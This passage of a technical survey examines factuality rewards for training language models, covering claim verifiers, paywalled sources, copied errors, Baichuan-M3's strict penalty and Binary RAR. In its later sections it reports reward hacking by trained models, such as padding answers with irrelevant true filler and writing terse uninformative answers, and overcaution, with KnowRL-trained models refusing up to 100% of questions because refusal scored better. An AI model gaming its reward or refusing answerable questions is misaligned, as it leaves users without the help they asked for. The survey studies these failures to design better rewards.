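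A developer can reduce this incentive by saving what the database returned, along with the vendor, field and time, and giving that record to the verifier. The verifier can then distinguish a figure from a licensed source from one the policy invented, but it still can't determine whether the source was right. In one AgenticFinBench response, an agent reported average inflation of 3% for 1915 to 1970 because it had found that number in reading notes on a book. The book itself gave about 2.5%.

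### What data connectors cover

Developers can link a model to a financial database through a connector, a set of tools that the model calls to request data. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such tools.

*BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, gives agents a market data tool similar to FactSet or Capital IQ. The tool supplies historical share prices, market indices, analysts' estimates and company accounts in a standard format. A second tool retrieves SEC filings. The benchmark also works as a reinforcement learning environment, so a model can use these tools during training.

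*Bypassing Document Ingestion* (2026) connects a model to data from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG). Its tools cover acquisitions, debt and equity, pension plans, and revenue by business, region and product. The connector in *FinRetrieval* (2026) covers more than 4,000 listed companies, with figures from their filings, earnings releases and investor presentations.

Much of the information in proprietary financial databases is also available for free. A company's reported revenue, for example, is in its public filings, so a connector to the database mainly saves the work of finding and reading them. A connector is more useful for consensus estimates and long price histories, which a verifier often can't get elsewhere, so a developer with a limited budget should license those first.

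To make companies comparable, vendors often move items between categories, so their standardised figure for operating profit can differ from the one in the company's filing. A verifier that relies on the vendor's figure could refute a number that the policy copied correctly from the filing. It should use the filing for claims about what the company reported, and the standardised figure for comparisons between companies.

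These tools mostly cover listed companies, so claims about a private company's accounts or a rarely traded bond may stay unresolved even with a connector. Vendors' contracts also often restrict "derived data" (anything a customer calculates from the licensed figures), and a large set of training verdicts could count as derived data.

A connector to a vendor's database can check a claim about a consensus estimate only against that vendor's figure, so the verdict should name the vendor and the date of the estimate.

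## Ordinary web pages used in place of authoritative sources

When a verifier can't open a journal article, a judgment or a vendor's database, it usually finds a free page on the same subject, such as a health site's summary, a law firm's blog or a forum post. If that page seems to settle the claim, the verifier returns a definite verdict, and the developer's rule for unresolved claims doesn't apply.

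### One health claim from query to verdict

The invented answer about metformin claimed that vitamin B12 deficiency affects about one user in five after ten years. Suppose only one study has measured the ten-year rate, and its paywalled table gives one in eight. The verifier searches for "metformin B12 deficiency rate ten years" and finds four pages.

| Page found | What it contains | Verdict from that page alone |
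|---|---|---|
| The journal's page for the study | An abstract about blood sugar | Unresolved |
| Drug-information site | "Long-term use can lower vitamin B12" | Unresolved |
| Online pharmacy's blog | "Up to 20% of long-term users have low B12", with no source | Supported, if the judge matches 20% with one in five |
| Forum post | "My doctor told me one in five get deficient" | Supported, if the judge trusts the post |

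The blog gives an upper limit, covers low B12 levels as well as true deficiency, and doesn't specify a time period. A careful judge would leave the claim unresolved, but one that mainly compares topics and numbers would accept it, and the forum post would seem to confirm it.

This reverses what the policy learns. Under the core of Chen's reward, the answer scored 0.40 with the unsupported figure and 0.50 without it. Once the verifier marks the figure as supported, the full answer scores 3/5, or 0.60, so the update makes the policy more likely to state a wrong number.

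Search tends to return ordinary web pages because it matches texts by topic. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that retrieval systems often convert texts into lists of numbers and pick the texts whose numbers are closest to the query's. Searching for a claim that a treatment reduces a symptom therefore returns papers that mention both, whether they confirm the effect, refute it or study something else.

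The surrounding program can also hide the gap from the judge. *L-MARS* (2025) describes a legal research agent that deletes every search result containing an access error before its judge reads the evidence, so the judge cannot detect that a better source exists. The judge requests a new search for primary legal sources unless some result contains a specific rule, statute or holding, but a blog post that misstates a specific rule could pass that test. A safer design would keep the blocked page's title and include a note that the program could not open the page.

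### Reliable sites block more AI crawlers

Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to leave alone. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on about 3,200 reputable news sites and 490 misinformation sites. It found that 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites' share had been 23% in September 2023.

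Some of these crawlers only collect training text. Others, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, fetch pages to answer a user's question. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites barred ChatGPT-User, compared with under 5% of the misinformation sites. Suppose nine in ten relevant pages are on reputable sites, and that 45% of those sites and 5% of the others bar the verifier's crawler. The unreliable share of the pages it is allowed to open would then rise from 10% to about 16%. The effect could be smaller, because obeying robots.txt is voluntary and a search engine may still supply a snippet of a barred page.

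Academic publishers also block automated requests. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch collected 168,021 links from three models' answers to expert-written questions in 32 fields. Depending on the model, 6.6% to 17.0% of the links returned error 403, meaning the site refused the request. Most of these led to academic publishers, including MDPI, whose articles are free to read. In law, the share was only 3% to 9%.

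When the researchers tried 383 of the refused links in an automated browser, 84% still led to a block or paywall, 16% opened normally and one was dead. A refusal is therefore almost no evidence that a source is fake, though it does make checking harder. On MisCiteBench, another benchmark that Rao and colleagues cite, systems detected wrong citations almost perfectly when they could open the cited paper, but were only 66% to 80% accurate when it was behind a paywall.

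### Which sites AI search cites

The quality of the substitutes varies with the question. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put 20 English questions about mental health to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Government sites and commercial health sites each received 22.6% of the citations, and academic sources received 21.6%. Academic sources made up 56.9% of citations for questions about whether a treatment works. Commercial sites such as drugs.com and GoodRx had their highest share, 33.7%, for questions about medications. A few very long ChatGPT answers about medications and guidelines strongly affect these figures.

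Copilot's sources on dietary supplements were much weaker. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* classified 3,081 of Copilot's links and found that 61.4% led to blogs and other unregulated medical sites. The study counted supplement manufacturers' websites as "verified", so its figure of 72.7% for unverified sources may be too low.

A site's name can reveal little about who wrote the page. Zha and Chang (2026) found in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* that Google's health summaries in the US cited YouTube more often than the Mayo Clinic, the CDC or the World Health Organization. The most-cited channels across countries included the hospital group Mass General Brigham and The Infographics Show, a general-interest channel. A fact-checking prompt in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* has the model cite its sources by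 domain, so a video from either channel would be cited as "youtube.com".

In finance, models cite official sources mainly when a public register answers the question. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) reports that when a model recommended financial advisory firms, 20.7% of citations went to government sites, mostly registers of advisers. When it recommended doctors, the share was 0.3%. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found that answers to questions about the best banks cited the comparison sites Bankrate and NerdWallet most, followed by business news.

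In 2026, the British consumer group Which? asked five AI tools 15 money questions and rated their accuracy between 58% and 67%. ChatGPT cited a Reddit thread on reducing council tax, and Google's summary linked to an Instagram video on how many tax-free savings accounts a person can hold. Google fairly objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, but the examples show that these tools can cite social media posts as evidence.

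Researchers have studied legal questions less systematically. In September 2025, Which? tested six tools on 40 questions, some of them legal. When asked about slow broadband, three tools missed that only some providers have signed the voluntary code on guaranteed speeds, and two of them wrongly told customers they could leave any contract without a penalty. Laughlin also reports in *Can you trust AI?* that the tools often overlooked legal differences between parts of the UK. Which? did not publish a count of the sources behind the legal answers.

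Estimates of how much AI search relies on forums differ widely. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports that 0.4% of 4,932 citations from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 led to Reddit, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports 1.6% across several AI search engines. Rao and colleagues found that Reddit made up 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links, although the prompt asked for academic or scholarly sources. Their count may include pages that the model found but did not cite. Even so, a developer can't assume that one model's search behavior carries over to another.

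### How often the cited pages exist and support the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. The studies of cited sites concern the third question. Rao and colleagues measured whether sources exist and found that, among the fields below, links failed most often in medicine.

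| Field | Links that failed, all models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare and medicine | 10.8% | 17.4% | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| Economics | 6.2% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Business | 5.4% | 5.0% | 6.6% | 3.0% |

These rates exclude refused requests. Law was in neither the ten worst fields nor the five best, so its rate was between 6.2% and 8.3%.

In a second set of answers, from ten models and research agents, 5% to 18% of links failed. The researchers classed 3% to 13% of all links as invented because the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Some of those pages may have existed without being archived. Google's research agent had the highest rate of links classed as invented, at 13.3%. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%, and most of that agent's failed links led to real pages that had since disappeared.

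Failed links are easy to reduce. When the researchers gave three models a tool that tests links and checks the archive, fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers failed. The tool could not determine whether another 10% to 20% worked, largely because pages were blocked or restricted.

SourceCheckup tests whether medical sources support the statements that cite them. It generates questions from medical web pages, asks models to answer with sources, and splits each answer into statements. A language model then compares every statement with every cited page, and a statement passes if at least one page supports it. In the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the judging model agreed with the majority of three doctors in 88% of cases.

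*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, published version) tested seven models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support. These models are now old, so current rates may be lower.

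*Evaluating GPT-4 Responses on Scars or Keloids for Patient Education* found that 95.8% of the real references GPT-4 gave supported the content, which seems to contradict this. But that study counted references, whereas SourceCheckup counts statements, and an answer can have three good references and still contain a statement that none of them covers.

In the preprint, only 3.4% to 7.1% of working links led to sites with paywalled content. This is consistent with models citing free pages in place of paywalled ones. However, a third of the questions came from free Mayo Clinic pages and another third from Reddit, so many answers may not have needed a paywalled source. SourceCheckup scores a statement the same whether its support comes from a clinical trial or a blog, which is why some verifiers also rank their sources.

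### Fixed lists, source levels and learned choice

The simplest method is to consult sources in a fixed order. Liu and colleagues instructed their legal agents to look up reporter citations in CourtListener first, and described open web search as a tool for checking that a case exists. This works well in law, where a developer can name the right collection in advance.

A website's prominence score is a poor substitute for such a list. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) gives "domain authority" scores for sites that ChatGPT cited on health. WebMD scores 94, while the MSD Manuals, a long-established medical reference, score 73. AMBOSS, a reference for doctors, scores 54, one point below the skin-cream brand Eucerin.

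Another method labels each verdict with the kind of evidence behind it. The system in Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, uses five levels:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| L1 | Running code or another direct check |
| L2 | Academic papers |
| L3 | Official documents and books |
| L4 | Web pages, news and forums |
| L5 | The model's own memory |

This order doesn't suit every field. For a tax limit, the tax authority's notice is more authoritative than any academic paper. L4 also groups newspaper reports with anonymous posts.

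Yang tested the system with source levels on 95 claims. It got 87 right and two wrong, and abstained on six. GPT-5.4 with ordinary web search got 93 right and two wrong, so the system's abstentions did not reduce the number of errors. Five of the six abstentions rested on L4 evidence, but most of the claims did too, so this only weakly suggests that the levels identify unsafe verdicts.

A verifier can also learn where to search. *ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network either to stop or to choose its next search from seven options: the general web, counter-evidence, arXiv (a free archive of research papers), Wikipedia, fact-checking sites, social media and Reddit. The network receives a reward when a search makes the verdict more reliable, a bonus for an authoritative source, and a small penalty for each search.

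The network learned to vary its sources by subject, sending 34.5% of its searches on health claims to fact-checking sites and 26.4% of those on scientific claims to arXiv. But it can reach PubMed, court records and company filings only through a general web search.

On Covid claims, the system was 60% accurate with the large model DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 56% for the best competing method. With a smaller model, it was 48% accurate, compared with 52%. Each trial used 50 claims, so each difference is about two claims.

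### When an ordinary page is good enough

Ordinary pages are often right, since many of their writers work from the authoritative source. Yang's 93 correct verdicts out of 95 may be only weak evidence of this, because GPT-5.4 got 92 right without any search, so most of the claims were probably common knowledge.

When Copilot answered questions about cancer drugs, drugs.com and the Mayo Clinic's website accounted for 40.2% of its citations, according to *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*. The researchers judged its sources mostly reliable. They also examined a Gemini feature that searches the web and marks passages green if it finds similar content and orange if it finds a possible conflict. Passages in both colours were mostly accurate, so an orange mark did not reliably indicate an error.

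Strict lists of trusted sites also create coverage gaps. When Wang and colleagues removed Reddit and Twitter from their system's options, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 63.3%. The drop amounts to only five of 30 claims, but it is plausible because a public figure's own post is the best source for what that person announced. A list can also exclude local authorities. For health questions in English, Zha and Chang found that 48.2% of Google's citations in Australia were to Australian sites, compared with 2.3% to Indian sites in India and 0.2% to Nigerian sites in Nigeria. A list of famous American and international institutions would preserve that imbalance. Searching in the local language raised the share of local citations in Japan from 16.6% to 57.5%.

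A developer can set the standard of evidence according to the claim. An established health site is enough for "metformin lowers blood sugar". An exact rate, a legal deadline or a court's holding needs the original source, or a page that quotes and links to it. When only ordinary pages support such a claim, the verifier can return "supported by secondary sources", which should earn less than full credit.

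The developer can set the credit for claims with only secondary support by buying access to the authoritative sources and checking a sample of those claims. If 80% turn out to be true, a score of 0.8 is reasonable. The developer needs to recheck this figure regularly, because the policy may learn to repeat popular errors, which would lower the percentage.

### One error copied across many pages

Agreement between pages is strong evidence only if their authors worked independently. If ordinary pages are right about a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, and a claim is as likely to be true as false before the search, one supporting page raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%. Three independent pages raise it to 98%. If two of the three pages copied the third, the probability stays at 80%, and a 50% chance of such copying lowers it from 98% to 86%.

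AI search often cites copies of other sources. Among the citations for nursing homes, *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* found a group of commercial sites that repackage data from Care Compare, the US government's comparison service. Shared ownership also calls for caution. Healthline and Medical News Today, which together received 29 of the 76 citations to commercial health sites in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, belong to the same company.

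ToE shows how a verifier can reward repetition. A language model labels each page as a primary report or a republication, but Wang and colleagues don't list that label among their scoring network's inputs. They trained the network on reliability scores that reflect both the amount of evidence and the agreement between sources, so several copies of one error could raise the network's confidence in that error.

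A second model won't catch the error if it reads the same pages, as with a shared financial database. Rasheed and colleagues point out that reviewing agents often share the writing agent's evidence. They also warn that fabricated papers have entered Google Scholar, where AI systems can summarise them and later authors can cite them as established results.

A verifier can avoid counting copies as confirmation by following each page's links and references back to the earliest source and treating pages that share a source as one piece of evidence. Identical wording or the same unusual mistake suggests copying even when a page names no source. In the metformin example, if the doctor in the forum post got the figure from the pharmacy's blog, the two pages count as a single unsourced claim.

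## A medical model trained to treat unresolved claims as errors

Baichuan-M3 is a medical language model the Chinese company Baichuan released in January 2026. Its training used a strict default, which penalized the model as much for a claim the verifier could not settle as for one the evidence refuted. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for this penalty and compares the model with a version trained without it.

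The company's previous model, described in *Baichuan-M2* (2025), was trained mainly with rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria for a good answer. Dou and colleagues found that once a model met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to gain the remaining points, which raised the risk of hallucination. They added a claim verifier to counter this, but rare details are also the hardest to confirm from free sources.

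### How the verifier reaches its verdicts

GPT-5 was too slow to extract claims during training, so Dou and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate it. The small model found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found, compared with 30.5% for a similar model without this training. The policy was not penalized for errors in the claims the small model missed. The final evaluation used GPT-5 itself, so it would have shown if the policy had merely learned to make errors that the small model overlooked.

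A search agent then checks each claim against medical sources such as clinical guidelines. It searches until it judges the evidence sufficient, and labels the claim "supported", "refuted" or "uncertain". Dou and colleagues describe the sources only as authoritative, so it is unclear how many paywalled papers the agent could open.

One training step can produce thousands of claims, but many are repeated in different words across answers to the same question. The researchers stored the verdicts in a two-level cache. One level reuses a verdict when a new claim has the same wording as a stored one, and the other when a numerical comparison of the texts indicates nearly the same meaning. The share of claims covered by the cache rose from under 40% to about 80%, and external searches fell by about 85%.

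If the agent misses a source once and caches "uncertain", later paraphrases of the claim can receive the same penalty without a new search. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that comparing claims by meaning can also confuse two that differ only in the dose of a drug. They rely on a later filtering step to limit the damage, but that step also groups claims by similarity, so it may not separate two doses that the cache has already confused.

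### What one uncertain claim costs

The filtering step keeps one claim from each group of near-duplicates and gives it a weight. The factuality reward is then

−(total weight of refuted and uncertain claims) / (total weight of all claims)

With four equally weighted claims, one of them uncertain, the factuality reward is −0.25. It is also −0.25 if the evidence refutes that claim.

The metformin answer makes four claims. The one about weight gain is refuted, and the one-in-five figure is unresolved. With equal weights, the answer's factuality reward is −0.50. Deleting either claim raises the reward to −0.33, so the policy gains as much from deleting a figure that may be true as from deleting a false claim.

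The full penalty applies only to answers that already do well on the rubric. The rubric score, or task reward, runs from 0 to 1, and a "gate" computed from it scales the penalty:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 × (task reward − 0.85)))

total reward = task reward + gate × factuality reward

The gate is close to 0 when the task reward is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95. The table shows how the gate affects an answer in which one claim in four is uncertain.

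| Task reward | Gate | Cost of the uncertain claim | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.748 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.019 | 0.781 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.725 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.231 | 0.669 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.248 | 0.702 |

Dou and colleagues designed the gate so that the model would learn to reason about medicine before the penalty took effect. In this example, however, raising the task reward from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the total reward, so the policy would earn more with a slightly worse answer. This can happen whenever refuted and uncertain claims make up more than 8% of the total weight.

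Longer answers reduce the problem. In a test of the extractor, the average answer contained about 47 claims, so a single uncertain claim would lower the score by at most about 0.02. The policy would still gain from including a claim that met a rubric criterion worth more than that. A true but unresolved detail that meets no criterion only lowers the score, so the policy learns to leave it out.

The weights are meant to penalize errors in the core diagnosis more than errors in side remarks. Each claim's weight is its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer, which is a questionable measure of medical importance. A trivial claim that fills a whole sentence matches it closely and gets a high weight, while a wrong dose in a long sentence with five other facts may get a lower one. A policy could therefore reduce its penalty by packing doubtful claims into long sentences, although Dou and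 colleagues don't report that this happened.

### Fewer refuted claims and fewer uncertain ones

The researchers evaluated the model on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers against criteria written by doctors. They also ran the claim verifier on the same answers, searching afresh for every claim instead of using the cache. Their hallucination rate counts a refuted claim as 1 and an uncertain one as 0.5, which penalizes uncertain claims less than the training reward did. The last column applies these weights to the published rates.

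| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factuality penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |

The penalty cut refuted claims by 48% and uncertain ones by 43%, but lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. For a medical model, that drop is acceptable if most of the uncertain claims were wrong.

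Baichuan-M3 has a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.2 only because it makes fewer uncertain claims. Its share of refuted claims is slightly higher. Some of GPT-5.2's uncertain claims may be true statements that the search agent could not confirm. Baichuan-M3 learned from the same kind of verifier to avoid such statements.

The rates are shares of all claims, so they would also fall if the model added supported statements and kept its errors. Such padding alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because halving the refuted share would require almost twice as many claims. But some padding is possible, and the comparison doesn't include the number of claims per answer.

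In a separate experiment, Dou and colleagues compared three training runs from the same starting point. Without a factuality penalty, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68 and the hallucination rate rose to 0.08. A fixed penalty reduced hallucinations but severely damaged medical reasoning. With the final method, the hallucination rate fell to about 0.035 and the HealthBench score was about 0.665.

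The final method added the gate, the grouping of claims and the weights together, so the experiment can't show which of them protected the score. It also didn't vary the penalty for uncertain claims. A run that penalised only refuted claims would have shown how much of the lost detail was due to the strict default.

### Errors that the model "knew" were errors

Dou and colleagues also used knowledge probes, which compare a model's internal representation of a fact with what the model writes. For example, a model may internally represent that metformin doesn't cause weight gain but write that it does. If the internal representation is wrong too, they call the result an "honest error".

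After training with the penalty, the two matched for 88.3% of supported claims, and the share of refuted claims for which they matched rose to 44.9%. Dou and colleagues conclude that the training added little knowledge and mainly stopped the model from contradicting what it had already learned. This is plausible, since a penalty marks a claim as failed without supplying the right answer.

They also describe the remaining errors as predominantly honest, which is an overstatement because the output fully matched the model's internal representation in fewer than half of the refuted claims.

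The published probe results cover only supported and refuted claims. Probing the uncertain claims that disappeared in training would reveal more about the strict default. If the model had internally represented most of them as true, the penalty probably suppressed knowledge.

### How many penalised claims are true

Dou and colleagues did not measure how many of the dropped claims were true but had no source the agent could reach. The closest available evidence comes from *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which compared a verifier's verdicts with errors that clinicians had marked in answers about mental health and pregnancy. For each claim, GPT-5.4 read ten passages from a collection of 30.3 million medical passages and chose "supported", "refuted", "no evidence" or, if the evidence conflicted, "ambiguous".

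| Verdicts counted as errors | Share of flags that were right | Share of clinicians' errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 56.4% | 25.6% |
| Refuted or no evidence | 46.8% | 41.9% |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 47.1% | 55.8% |

Strict scoring, which counts "no evidence" as an error, found more than twice as many errors, which supports using it in medicine. It also raised many false alarms. The percentages are consistent with a total of 86 errors. If that is the right total, strict scoring added 38 flags, of which only 14 were correct. The other 24, about 63%, fell on text in which the clinicians had marked no error.

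The clinicians may have missed some errors, and Baichuan's search agent may find more evidence than ten passages contain. But the researchers had balanced this set, and false alarms are more common in ordinary answers, where errors are rarer. On the full dataset, the published scores imply that counting "no evidence" as an error lowered the share of flags that were correct from about 5.6% to 3.2%.

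The choice of search tool also had a large effect. GPT-5.4 returned "no evidence" for 26.0% of the claims when it used a widely used medical retriever, and for 8.0% of the same claims when it used a newer general-purpose one. Under a strict default, replacing the search tool could therefore greatly change the penalty for the same answers.

Outside medicine, Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore's labels by hand in October 2026. Two annotators read search results for 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. A verifier may therefore reject claims that search results support, and treating unresolved claims as errors penalizes a model for these mistakes as well as for missing evidence.

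### Padding an answer with true statements

A penalty based on the share of bad claims encourages dilution, in which the policy adds true statements of little value instead of removing errors. If one of four claims is false, adding four true ones cuts the error rate from 25% to 12.5%.

Baichuan-M3's filter counts paraphrases of one fact only once, so repeating a true fact doesn't dilute the penalty. Dou and colleagues say that the weighting neutralises inflated claim counts, but their formula still lets different facts dilute the penalty. Four new true claims with the same weight as the others would halve it there too. The rubric might discourage such padding if one of its criteria penalises irrelevant material.

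Chen and colleagues faced both padding and answers that were too short. An answer with a single correct fact has the same perfect precision as a detailed answer with 50 correct facts, so a model can score well by saying very little. They report that using a factuality score directly as the reward led to less detailed or less relevant answers. They therefore tested two additions to F/(T+1), the core of their reward. The first is λ·log(1+F), which grows with the number of supported claims, F. The second is μ, which is added if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model.

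The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred an answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Core term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Core and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
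| Core and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Core, strong detail (λ = 0.1) and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In this comparison, the core term alone made answers less relevant but not less detailed. Detail probably didn't fall because the 1 in the denominator gives an answer with one true claim a score of 0.50 and an answer with ten true claims 0.91. The detail term made answers even less relevant because the model added general statements that were true but off topic. The relevance term largely fixed this, and the main published model uses it without the detail term.

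The number of unsupported claims fell by about half in most versions. This result has the same gap as Baichuan's. VeriScore's "unsupported" class includes inconclusive claims, so some of the roughly 11 claims that disappeared from the average answer may have been true.

### Filler in the reproduction

Amatya and colleagues found that Chen's reward still gives credit for filler, their term for claims that are true but irrelevant to the question. When they asked one of their trained models for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous ones. The core term gave this answer 0.93. A relevant biography with three quarters of its claims supported would score at most about 0.85, including 0.1 for relevance.

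That answer came from a run in which the researchers left out the relevance term. When they repeated the training with it, the reward still rose with the number of filler claims, because the term adds at most 0.1. In the repeated run, 36% of the biographies contained filler.

This doesn't show that the reward taught the model to write filler. Among the methods that produced long answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained filler, and Chen's method was at the low end. The training was also much shorter than the original. The relevance labels are uncertain too, since annotators confirmed only 55% of the automatic check's "irrelevant" labels.

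Penalizing unresolved claims is a concern when evidence is missing, because a model can replace those claims with filler, which is usually easy to verify. A model that would be penalized for stating the ten-year rate of B12 deficiency can instead describe what the vitamin does, which can be checked on any health site. The answer is then scored as more accurate, but the patient learns nothing about the risk.

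*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports a similar problem in the reasoning that models write before an answer. Each sentence earned 1 if it was faithful to the supplied text and −1 if not, and the model began to write correct sentences that added no information. In response, the researchers penalized the model for repeatedly returning to the same point. Like Baichuan's grouping, the penalty discourages repetition but not irrelevant new facts.

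### When refusing pays better than answering

A strict reward can also make a model too cautious. Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case in KnowRL, a method for short questions with known answers. A correct answer scores 2 points, a wrong one scores −1, and declining to answer scores 1. If p is the chance of being right, answering scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds.

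In four of their training runs, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the questions. A run with the published preparatory training and settings refused only 0.2%, so the refusals also depend on the training setup. But the model that KnowRL's developers released also refused 93.0% of 500 questions from the SimpleQA test, up from 10.2% before training. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because that measure excludes refusals.

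Missing evidence would increase the incentive to refuse. Suppose a search-based verifier replaced the answer key and could confirm only 70% of the correct answers. If unconfirmed answers counted as errors, a model that is right 90% of the time would get credit for only 63% of its answers. That is below the break-even point of two thirds, so the model would score higher by refusing every question.

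*TruthRL* (2025) describes a related failure caused by the verifier. When the researchers replaced a language model judge with simple rules, the trained model abstained on the vast majority of questions. Its hallucination rate was 3.6%, compared with 19.4% with the judge, but its truthfulness score fell from 37.2 to −3.6. Simple rules probably reject many correct answers because of their wording, which has the same effect on training as rejecting them for lack of a source.

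Baichuan-M3 has some protection against this collapse, because an empty answer meets few of the positive rubric criteria and the gate removes most of the penalty from answers with a low task reward. The remaining risk is that the model keeps answering but omits specific details, which might barely change the overall HealthBench score.

### Accepting claims that match medical consensus

Baidu chose a less strict rule for a model that explains medical reports to patients. Its verifier, described in *G-CARL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), searches drug labels, textbooks and clinical guidelines. If it finds no explicit evidence, it still accepts a claim that reflects established medical consensus and doesn't conflict with medical knowledge. Binary RAR, the reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), is even less strict and accepts every claim that the evidence doesn't contradict.

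Xie and colleagues also require each claim to be relevant to the report or the patient's question. They call a claim valid if it passes both checks, and combine two measures in the reward. Precision is the share of claims that are valid. Coverage is the number of valid claims divided by a target for that case, up to a maximum of 1. The factuality reward is their harmonic mean, which is low if either measure is low:

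2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

With a target of four claims, an answer with three valid claims out of four scores 0.75. Adding four true but irrelevant statements lowers the score to 0.50, whereas under Baichuan's factuality formula the same addition would halve the penalty. Saying very little also lowers the score, since an answer with a single valid claim gets only 0.40.

With this reward and a checklist for each case, the share of supported claims rose from 93.5% to 96.6% for one of the researchers' models, and the share of checklist items covered rose from 60.7% to 72.2%. Without search in the factuality reward, the share of supported claims was 94.3%, so the evidence helped even though the verifier could fall back on consensus. These figures aren't comparable with Baichuan's, because the tasks and verifiers differ.

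The consensus rule is sensible for textbook facts that the search misses. But the verifier has to identify the consensus from its training, so it may accept advice from a guideline that has since changed. The rule also helps little with specific figures. No general consensus covers the rate of B12 deficiency after ten years on metformin, so a careful verifier would still reject a correct figure if the only study was behind a paywall.

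## A reward that accepts every claim it cannot contradict

Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) uses the lenient default of not penalizing unresolved claims. An answer earns 0 if it contradicts the web pages retrieved for it and 1 otherwise. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University introduced the method in October 2025 in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*.

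A model trained this way might invent details that nobody can look up. The published results show no sign of this, but they come from subjects that the free web covers fairly well.

### How an answer earns 1 or 0

The researchers took real user questions from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those that call for checkable facts. Before training, they searched Google for each question, using a reference answer as the query, and stored up to ten pages. They discarded every question with fewer than three pages.

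During training, a keyword search retrieves the eight stored passages that best match the policy's answer. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against those passages for contradictions, such as a wrong date or figure. It is prompted to give full marks to an answer that "contains information that is NOT in the document, but DOES NOT contradict it".

Checking the whole answer at once is two to four times as fast as checking each claim separately. It also means a single refuted date reduces the score to 0, however many other statements are correct.

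The stored pages may also lack evidence that is available on the free web. The search that found them used a reference answer, so they may not cover details in the policy's output that were missing from that answer.

As in Chen's method, the update favours answers that score above their group's average. If all eight answers in a group pass, none is above average and the reward changes nothing. The training also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's output drifts from the starting model's. When the researchers made this penalty too weak, the model earned its reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty's weight prevented this.

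### A false rate that scores as well as a true one

In the earlier invented example, a doctor asks about metformin. The stored pages support the claims about the liver and vitamin B12 and refute the one about weight gain. They lack the paywalled ten-year rate of B12 deficiency, which is one in eight.

The table compares Binary RAR with two stricter rewards. The all-or-nothing reward in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1 only if the reference material supports every claim, and then deducts points for poor formatting and low information density. The last column shows the core of Chen's reward, F/(T+1).

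| Answer | Binary RAR | Every claim must be supported (before deductions) | Core of Chen's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two supported claims only | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
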